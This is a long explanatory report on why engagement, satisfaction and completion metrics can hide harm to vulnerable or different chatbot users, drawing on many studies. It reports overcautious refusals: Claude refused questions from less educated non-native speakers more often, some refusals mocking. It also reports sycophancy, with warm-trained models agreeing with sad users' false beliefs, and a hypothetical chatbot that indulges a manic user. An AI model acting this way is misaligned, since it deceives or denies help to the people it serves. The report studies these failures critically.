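The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated every item as essential to a flourishing life. Early versions included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she worded the items more broadly, so that any combination of senses was enough. The philosopher Jerome Segal argued that a life can go very well without one or another of her capabilities, and that nobody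 has a clear basis for fixing a minimum set. Broader wording avoids insulting people whose lives are going well, but it makes the list less useful for identifying people who are deprived.

A company that scored users' capabilities would also be overruling some of them about their own lives. Sen's position is milder. He accepted that pleasure and desire are relevant to someone's welfare, but thought a judgement about it should also take account of facts such as whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed. A company could therefore use a capability measure alongside satisfaction scores and look more closely when the two conflict.

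Rawls worried that hard cases, such as disability, distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that differences in need are widespread even outside the hard cases. But not every low score reflects an unmet need. People with expensive tastes are also hard to satisfy, and Rawls held them responsible for their own ends. A company that worked only to raise its lowest scores might devote much of its effort to people with expensive tastes.

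### Money as a measure of need

Economists often measure how much people value something by the most they would pay for it. This counts the poor for less, because an extra hundred pounds means more to someone who has little, as the London Review of Books' *Freer than others* notes in discussing Sen's work. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, then for a small gain

willingness to pay ≈ gain in welfare × income

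A feature that adds 0.01 to welfare is worth about £200 a year to someone with an income of £20,000 and about £2,000 to someone with £200,000. Even if the poorer person gained five times as much from it, they would pay only about £1,000. A company that ranks features by revenue or number of subscribers gives the same extra weight to richer users.

The amount others spend on a person can be just as misleading. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the risk-scoring programs that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and the health system spent less on Black patients because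 they had less access to care.

Cost here is like a rating that relates to need differently in each group. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on one group and $750 on another. A patient with three conditions in the first group and a patient with four in the second both cost $3,000 a year, so a program that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half. Removing it would have raised the share of Black patients receiving that care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the program's manufacturer and found that predicting a combination of health and cost removed most of the disparity. They could discover the error because medical records covered patients' illnesses as well as their costs. A chatbot's logs seldom contain a comparable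 second record of how the user is doing.

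## What do the scores show for people who are ill, lonely or in crisis?

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared how some people used ChatGPT with what the same people reported about their loneliness, social lives and dependence on the chatbot. They ran two studies, one of the live service and the other a month-long randomised trial.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched real ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, such as asking for comfort or showing affection. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations; a language model checked more than 3 million of them for up to 25 signs each. The researchers focused on people who use the voice feature, comparing a random sample of them with "power users", who had each been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

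Most signs of emotional use appeared in fewer than 1% of the typical power user's conversations, but a few people showed them in more than half of theirs. Many people do use AI this way occasionally. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants before the trial, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year, and 4% said they did so daily.

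Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, even among power users. Those who did also showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the automated labels pick up something real. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where the voice feature had started out.

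### What the trial randomised

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and a kind of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

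- loneliness
- time and contact with other people
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being without it
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

People who had the engaging voice talked with the chatbot the most, for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for people who typed. The voice did not seem to make them worse off. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those with either voice were slightly less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those who typed. These advantages faded with longer use.

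The condition "who spent the same time" weakens this result. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the voices then led people to talk for longer. Six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice, but someone who typed for that long was keener than most of the text group, so the comparison is no longer between similar people.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't measure the benefit of having one, and Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

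The least favourable results concern heavy use. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. These differences remained after adjusting for their earlier answers to the same questions. But apart from the five-minute minimum, participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation.

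The trial recruited 2,539 people but only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have fared better or worse than those who stayed. Both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18 and covered only English conversations with people in the United States, according to *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab.

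### Does heavy use cause loneliness, or loneliness heavy use?

The difference in loneliness between heavy and light users has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the extra use + gap that would exist anyway

Suppose heavy users score 2.6 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and light users score 2.1. If the heavy users would have scored 2.3 without the extra use, the extra use made them lonelier by 0.3. If they would have scored 2.8, it made them less lonely by 0.2, even though they are still lonelier than the light users. A chart of loneliness against minutes of use looks the same in both cases.

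Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes some of the gap that would exist anyway, but it can't remove the effects of later events. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, without either change causing the other.

Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to change first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected. Chatbot use may therefore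 be partly a cause of loneliness and partly a result of it. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, since the findings differ between the two measures.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But heavy users tended to remain so, and heavy use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start had wellbeing only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

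Zhang and colleagues suggest that time with chatbots displaces time with people. Heavier users reported less time with others in person, and people who reported less time with others had lower wellbeing. However, the answers about chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing all came from the second survey, so the researchers had to assume which caused which. Someone whose friends had moved away would also have less company, lower wellbeing and more time for a chatbot.

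A randomised experiment could separate these explanations by changing how much people use a chatbot. For instance, a company could ask heavy users to volunteer for a study and offer a randomly chosen half of them a daily limit. It would then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they kept to the limit:

effect of one daily minute = difference in loneliness / difference in daily minutes

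If the offer reduced use by 20 minutes a day and loneliness by 0.1 points, each daily minute of use would be adding 0.005 points to loneliness. This assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by changing how long people talk to the chatbot. The experiment would need careful supervision, because some participants may depend on the chatbot for support.

Kirk and colleagues ran a trial in which they set how often people talked to a chatbot, and they found no detectable effect on emotional health. But the longest sessions lasted ten minutes, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening.

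### Relief from loneliness

Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion app eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of such research, reports that the companion worked better than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an AI assistant designed for tasks. The relief was temporary and came largely from feeling heard.

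The same review describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion app reported better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not get it. This is closer to a measure of benefit than anything in the OpenAI and MIT trial, because the comparison group had no such app. But the study included only college students, so it left out nearly all older people. Loneliness is most widespread among the elderly and the young, according to an article on companion apps in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

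A companion chatbot may still help less than a person would. In another study in the review, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned fellow participant. The comparison was not entirely even, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

If every conversation makes someone feel less lonely for an hour, a survey at the end of each conversation will show an improvement each time, but a survey a month later may show none. A desperately lonely person may still have good reason to value that hour. However, a satisfaction metric resembles the first survey, so a company that relied on it could mistake temporary relief for recovery.

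A person's circumstances probably matter too. Users with few social ties who turn to AI companions for emotional support report lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). They have the most to gain from good company, but also the fewest friends to notice if things go badly.

### How many users are in crisis?

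OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The numbers of people in the last column are those shares multiplied by ChatGPT's weekly users, which TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put at more than 800 million.

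| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign. The numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because in any group of 800 million people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some will write to a chatbot about it.

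To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of trouble looks like, checked them with outside clinicians, and used a system that flags matching conversations. Such a system makes two kinds of mistake, missing people who are in trouble and flagging people who are not. Recall is the share of people in trouble that it catches, and

share flagged = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

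Suppose that 0.15% of users are suicidal, and that the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 0.22% of users, nearly half of them wrongly. If it wrongly flags two in 1,000 instead, it will flag 0.32% of users, even though the users are the same. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can greatly change its numbers. It gives no margins of error and warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with these.

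OpenAI also reported progress, estimating that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in these kinds of conversation. On difficult cases, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable. Both comparisons rated ChatGPT's replies and did not measure how users fared afterwards.

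### Why a person in trouble can look like an ideal customer

A hypothetical woman at the start of a manic episode sleeps three hours a night. At four in the morning she is still working with a chatbot on a plan to sell her house and market an invention. She opens the app thirty times a day, is delighted with it, and gives most replies a thumbs-up. The chatbot writes every letter and budget she asks for, so her tasks also count as complete.

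She would rank among the company's most successful users on all three families of metrics until her money ran out or her family took her to hospital. After that, the log would show only that she was no longer an active user.

A better reply could also lower her scores. If the chatbot questioned the plan and suggested that she sleep and talk to her doctor, she might give it a thumbs-down and close the app. A task-completion metric would count the unwritten letter to the estate agent as a failure. A company that tested both replies on users like her could therefore conclude that the harmful one was better.

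Parts of this pattern appear in real data. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found that approval was above average where users had come to believe something false. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot 8.6 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who discussed politics, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. In the Character.AI survey, people who used the platform most intensively at the start were the most likely to be using it a year later, which a company would normally count as good retention.

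But someone kept at home by illness may talk to a chatbot for hours because it is the best company available, and may be better off for it, so heavy use is not in itself a symptom. Illness can also reduce use. Someone who becomes depressed may stop writing altogether, and their log will look much like that of someone who got what they needed and left.

### Wrong answers for sad people

Some users also get worse answers because of how they feel. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had a model rewrite each one in a warmer tone without changing its content, and trained the five models on the rewrites. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions, all with checkable answers,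 about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers to plain questions more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness had no clear effect. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and tells them they are right.

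Training itself does not seem to have caused the drop in accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A company that relied on those tests could release a warm model without noticing that it had become less accurate for people who are sad.

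The effect may be smaller or larger in current products. Companies train their models in more elaborate ways, and instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that few real messages may combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. But people do ask chatbots about their symptoms while frightened or grieving, and they may struggle to notice a mistake.

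### Caregivers who gave two chatbots the same rating

People sometimes want warmth, and judges may not be able to tell when. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Carebot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after an ill relative, partner or friend. In a British survey that the researchers cite, almost half of 295 young carers reported a mental health problem of their own.

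Garg and colleagues made Carebot by training an open model, Gemma 3, on 9,500 artificial conversations written by another model, GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 also judged Carebot's replies against those of the unmodified Gemma, comparing each pair in both orders. It made the same choice both times for 46 pairs, and chose Carebot's reply in 39 of them (85%). Human reviewers also preferred Carebot and described its replies as warmer.

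Ninety young people in India then talked to one of the two chatbots about their own concerns.

| | Carebot | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 7.38 | 7.44 |
| Found it too practical | 49% | 13% |
| Found it too emotional | 22% | 47% |

The two chatbots' overall ratings are almost identical, perhaps partly because opposite complaints offset each other. But a caregiver who wanted someone to listen might have done better with one, and a caregiver who needed to arrange a hospital visit with the other. A company that collected only the ratings would conclude that the chatbots were interchangeable. Garg and colleagues suggest testing a version that first asks which kind of help the person wants.

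The first judge, GLM 5.2, had written Carebot's training data, so it may have preferred Carebot's replies because they were closer to its own style. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose each chatbot equally often, though it also tended to pick whichever reply came first. Both judges compared single replies to other people's messages, whereas the participants had whole conversations about their own lives.

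The user study has weaknesses too. The researchers assigned people to a chatbot by time slot rather than at random, and the groups differed. About seven in ten users of the unmodified model had caring duties, compared with about half of Carebot users, so some of the people who found Carebot too practical were not caregivers. Both chatbots had instructions to give practical, everyday help, and Carebot may simply have followed them more closely.

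One participant reported telling the unmodified model about suicidal thoughts and getting helpline numbers for the United States and Canada. Garg and colleagues had not stored the conversations, so they could not check the reply. None of their tests before the user study had examined whether a chatbot would refer people to services in their own country.

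## What do the scores show for people who differ in language, age, disability and skill?

A participant in India reported getting North American helpline numbers, which would have suited a user in Toronto. An agent can also succeed with one customer and fail with another who wants the same thing, because they word their requests differently or react differently to its questions. Researchers can easily miss this because they often test agents on simulated customers.

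### Real customers in place of simulated ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and an agent passes only if the database and the required details are right. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues gave the customer role to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant received written instructions for four shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with louder keys, and chatted with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

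| Age | Success, SAE (%) | Success, AAVE (%) | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. The length and politeness of people's messages don't seem to explain this, because the two groups barely differed in either. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, against 25.2% with SAE speakers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of dialect, since the groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways.

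The calibration error measures how far results with simulated customers differ from results with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing both customer and agent, then sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded, from never to always. They chose three tasks from each level, so the simulated success rate averages 50% by design. That average is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

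An average can be right even when the predictions behind it are wrong. For each level, let h be the success rate with people, s the rate with simulated customers, and w the level's share of all the attempts that people made. Then

calibration error = sum over the six levels of w × |h − s|

Suppose tasks fell into two groups with equal numbers of attempts, and simulated customers succeeded 20% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If real people succeeded 35% and 65% of the time, both averages would be 50%, but the calibration error would be 15 points. The American results are somewhat similar. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time.

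Even a perfect simulation would show some error by chance, because a task that failed five times in simulation might have succeeded on a sixth attempt. But both groups drew on the same 18 tasks, so this kind of chance doesn't explain why the error was over 70% larger for AAVE speakers.

Better instructions for the simulated customers may not solve the problem. They used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as real people did. When the researchers told them to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving them Indian names and a home in Mumbai improved predictions for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same approach worsened predictions for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. A company would need results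 from real people to know whether such a change had helped.

Simulation also gives a misleading picture of why conversations fail. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With real people, they blamed the agent for only 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%, often because a request was ambiguous or incomplete. Calling such a request the customer's error is debatable, because a good shop assistant would ask what the customer meant.

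Most groups in the study had about 40 people, but the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, so the 33.4% figure for that group is imprecise. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%) did not differ significantly. All the conversations were in English. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current agents would probably do better with everyone, but only another test with real people could show whether the gap has closed.

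### Reminders that nobody has to answer

High usage can also be a misleading sign of welfare among older adults. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2027), Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues look back on eight years of research with older adults. In their earlier studies, they put smart speakers in the homes of 26 people with mild cognitive impairment, each living with a care partner, and treated frequent interaction as a sign of success. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they kept repeating requests that the speaker had not understood.

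Seven of these pairs also tried a system that reminded them to take their medicine. About 38% of their interactions came from breakdowns. For example, someone asked whether the speaker was sure they had not already taken the pill, got no useful answer, and rephrased the question. If the researchers had fixed every breakdown and nothing else had changed, logged engagement would have fallen by about 38%.

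Care partners often set up the reminders, so the log also recorded them as the users, even though someone with cognitive impairment could benefit from a speaker without ever talking to it.

Zubatiy and colleagues are testing Robin, an assistant that runs on a language model, with older people who live independently in an assisted living community. Twice a day, at times the resident chooses, Robin starts a conversation with reminders, the weather or news of activities in the building. One resident asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work*?" If a resident hears a reminder and takes a pill without replying, the log shows no interaction, just as it would if the resident had been out of the room and missed the reminder. The researchers therefore talk to participants every week. The study is still at an early stage and has not yet shown whether Robin helps.

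Counting only replies would favour an assistant that makes people answer more questions. The extra conversation may benefit someone who enjoys a long chat with Robin, but it is a chore for someone who only wants the reminder.

### Finished tasks and the work of checking them

A sighted person can glance at a document to see whether an agent has changed the right paragraph. A blind person usually checks with a screen reader, software that speaks the screen's contents or sends them to a braille display, mostly one item at a time.

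Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent, running on GPT-5, that could operate programs such as Word and Excel for them. Over three weeks the participants issued 1,258 commands, and the agent completed 52.5% of them. It partly completed another 34%, getting through 68.3% of the necessary steps on average before it went wrong. A success rate counts these cases as plain failures, although some left the user with unwanted changes to find and undo. In one case, the agent kept adding new sheets to a spreadsheet because it did not recognise that it had finished. In another, it wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins.

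The 52.5% covers only the tasks participants chose to attempt. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. Others stopped asking for certain kinds of help after repeated failures, and a few who had trouble with advanced formatting in Word did not try similar tasks in the note-taking program OneNote. Giving up like this can raise a success rate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy commands and 20% of hard ones. A user who tries 50 of each gets a success rate of 50%. If the user stops trying 40 of the hard commands, the agent completes 42 of the remaining 60, or 70%.

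Participants also wanted help that would not count toward a completion score. They asked for explanations of unfamiliar menus, guidance when they got stuck, and a chance to approve anything hard to undo. "I may not want it to do the whole task for me," one said. An agent that taught this person how a program works could leave them more independent, but it would fail a test based only on whether the document had changed.

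An agent can complete a task correctly and still take a choice away from the user. *Morae* (2025) describes a field study of an online shopping agent with four blind or low-vision people. When asked to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to the basket, the agent did so without asking about preferences, although several products were available. Someone who could see the page might have noticed a flavour they preferred.

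Task completion is better evidence when researchers compare it with what the same people can do using their ordinary tools. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), screen-reader users attempted some unfamiliar computer tasks with a guidance tool designed for them and others with the help they would normally choose, which for eight of them included a chatbot. On average, they finished 1.5 out of 2 tasks with the tool and 0.5 with their usual help, and they reported less effort with the tool. This comparison comes close to measuring benefit. It also shows that access to a general chatbot does not guarantee usable instructions.

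Output is a common stand-in for programmers' productivity. In *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?*, Sesari, Mogos and colleagues (2026) studied 199 developers who mention a disability on their public GitHub profiles, comparing their work before and after the coding assistant Copilot became free in December 2024. Most disability groups saved changes less often but changed more code, and the researchers found no evidence that the effects differed between groups. They could not tell who had used Copilot, and everyone gained access at once, so the study can't show what Copilot caused. Its measures would also miss some of the most likely benefits. They would show no change for a developer with a motor impairment who produced the same code with half the typing, or for a blind developer who no longer had to ask a sighted colleague for help. Visually impaired professionals described this second benefit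 in interviews by Cha and colleagues.

### A stutter in the transcript

Voice systems have their own success score, the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

The correct transcript depends on what the user needs. Suppose a man who stutters says "I, I, I won", and the software writes "I won". The error rate is 0% if the correct transcript is what he meant, but 50% if it is every word he spoke, because two of the four words are missing. For *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), Toyin, Apampa and colleagues surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. The people who stutter generally preferred transcripts of the intended meaning for everyday use, while the therapists preferred transcripts of every spoken word for assessing patients. Few papers on recognising atypical speech state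 clearly which kind they aim for.

About 42% of the people who stutter used no voice-based AI. A common complaint was that assistants stop listening during a pause or a repetition. A test on complete recordings can't detect this problem, because the software always receives the whole sentence. Many respondents also stuttered much more in interviews and other formal situations, so a good average score on relaxed speech would be weak evidence that the system works when they most need it.

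Speech recognition can vary greatly among people with the same disability. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors with half of the participants' natural speech but recognized nothing that two participants said. These two often could not activate the device with its wake word, the name that makes it start listening.

Speed is also an incomplete measure for people who speak through a device because of a disability. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that developers have concentrated on helping these users produce words faster and have paid less attention to how they take part in a conversation. Speed does matter, because a joke that arrives ten seconds late may no longer be funny, but suggested phrases that save time can make someone sound less like themselves. Some disabled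 people also prefer a voice that sounds disabled to a clearer one.

### The same question from a different person

Someone can also get a worse answer because of personal details given to the model. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user before the question, and compared the answers.

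On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a non-native English speaker or someone with little formal education. Accuracy fell most when both were true. On the science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Country made little difference for highly educated users of GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did significantly worse for users from Iran.

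Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some of these refusals imitated broken English. A user who is refused cannot tell that the model would have answered someone else.

A standard accuracy test resembles the version without a biography, so a company could publish a good score and never see these differences. However, the biographies were mostly artificial and often exaggerated, and few people describe themselves before asking a science question. The models are also long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

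The method is still useful because chatbots can now use details from a user's earlier conversations. A company could check for harm by asking its current model the same factual questions with different user histories and comparing the answers. Those details may also improve an answer. In the British experiment on personal advice, participants reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up when GPT-4o had their personal details.

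### Who gains from the same assistant?

AI often helps people with less education or skill the most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several documents about a business problem and write a reply to their boss. They randomly gave some participants an assistant running on GPT-4.1.

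Without the assistant, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. The assistant raised scores by 0.834 standard deviations in the more educated group and by 1.242 in the less educated group, which cut the gap to 0.139. A company that saw only the assisted scores would find the two groups performing almost equally well, and could miss that the less educated group had gained about 50% more.

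Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had not merely handed the work over. But they still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had also used it. Heavy users did well on the original task whether or not they put in much effort themselves, but only those who put in much effort did much better on the later questions. People chose how hard to work, so this last comparison does not show that effort caused the higher scores.

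*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some of its customer service staff an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. The assistant narrowed the performance gap between staff, partly by making the best performers worse. On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

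Staff whose ratings had been lowest before the experiment improved most. Those in the top fifth received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers had to return. They also spent longer away from each chat, which suggests that the tool disrupted the way they handled several customers at once. The average rise in ratings therefore did not reflect the experience of customers served by the company's best staff.

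In Kenya, AI advice appears to have widened the gap. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave about half of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 assistant on the messaging service WhatsApp, and the rest a business guide. Among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median, the assistant raised an index of revenue and profit by 0.19 standard deviations. Among the others, it lowered the index by 0.09. The two groups were about the same size, so

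average effect = ½ × 0.19 + ½ × (−0.09) = 0.05

which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the later published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The loss is the more certain of the two results, because profits varied more among the stronger businesses.

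Engagement metrics would not have shown this. Otis and colleagues found that 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones used the assistant, and that the two groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The researchers also trained a model to tell the groups apart, but it did no better than chance on either the questions or the advice.

The groups followed different advice. Weaker owners who had the assistant were more likely to cut prices or spend money on advertising, which lowers profit unless enough new customers come. Stronger owners more often found something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. How much an owner benefited from the same advice therefore depended on what they chose to do with it. The researchers did the text analysis behind this account after seeing the results, so it is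 less certain than the difference in performance.

The Argentine and Alibaba experiments don't replicate the Kenyan one, because they gave people a much narrower task. A participant in Argentina could hand in most of a good draft, while an owner in Kenya received about two dozen suggestions on average and had to decide which to try. But task type can't be the whole explanation. Cruces and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues, who found that less experienced software developers gained more from a coding assistant, and Daniotti and colleagues, who found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

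## How does an average hide a group that is in the data?

The GPT-4 assistant in Kenya had almost no average effect because stronger businesses gained while weaker ones lost. An average can also rise while a small group suffers badly. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the welfare of 98% of users by 0.10 points each and lowers that of the other 2% by 2.0 points each. The average change is

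0.98 × 0.10 − 0.02 × 2.0 = 0.058

Even an A/B test that measured welfare perfectly would favour the release, although each person in the small group loses twenty times as much as anyone else gains. Someone who cares only about total welfare might accept that trade-off, but a company that sees only the average can't consider it, because the average would be the same if everyone had gained 0.058. *Beyond ATE* (2025) gives the example of a new interface that makes experienced users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away.

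### Messages or people

An average over messages gives the most weight to whoever writes the most. Han and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of Meta's chatbot, but they calculated the rate of hearts per prompt, using at least a million prompts for each version. Someone who wrote 100 prompts therefore counted 100 times as much as someone who wrote one.

Suppose 90 light users each send 5 messages a week and 10 heavy users each send 105, so the heavy users send 70% of all messages. A new version raises the share of good replies by 10 percentage points for heavy users and lowers it by 5 points for light users.

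average over messages = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = +5.5

average over people = 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

A company should average over messages to estimate how many bad replies its system produces, but it has to count each person once to learn how users are doing.

Counting prompts also affects the margin of error. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but prompts from the same person tend to get similar reactions. The 28% rise in hearts would probably remain significant after correcting for this. The 9.7% rise was only just significant (p = 0.034), and a variance one fifth larger would have made it non-significant.

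Heavy users can still dominate when each person counts once, because they are more likely to turn up during a short test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, describe a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users. In general, someone who visits on any given day with probability p appears in a test of k days with probability

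1 − (1 − p)^k

A person who visits about once a month has a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 38% chance in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues propose a statistical correction that removed most of the resulting bias in simulations. The correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, so it is least reliable when a version drives people away.

### How many people a test needs

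A company that suspects harm to a particular group can compare the two versions within that group. The chance that a test will detect a real effect is called its power. For a power of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a common rule gives the number of people needed in each arm of the test (the people who get one version):

n = 16 × variance / effect²

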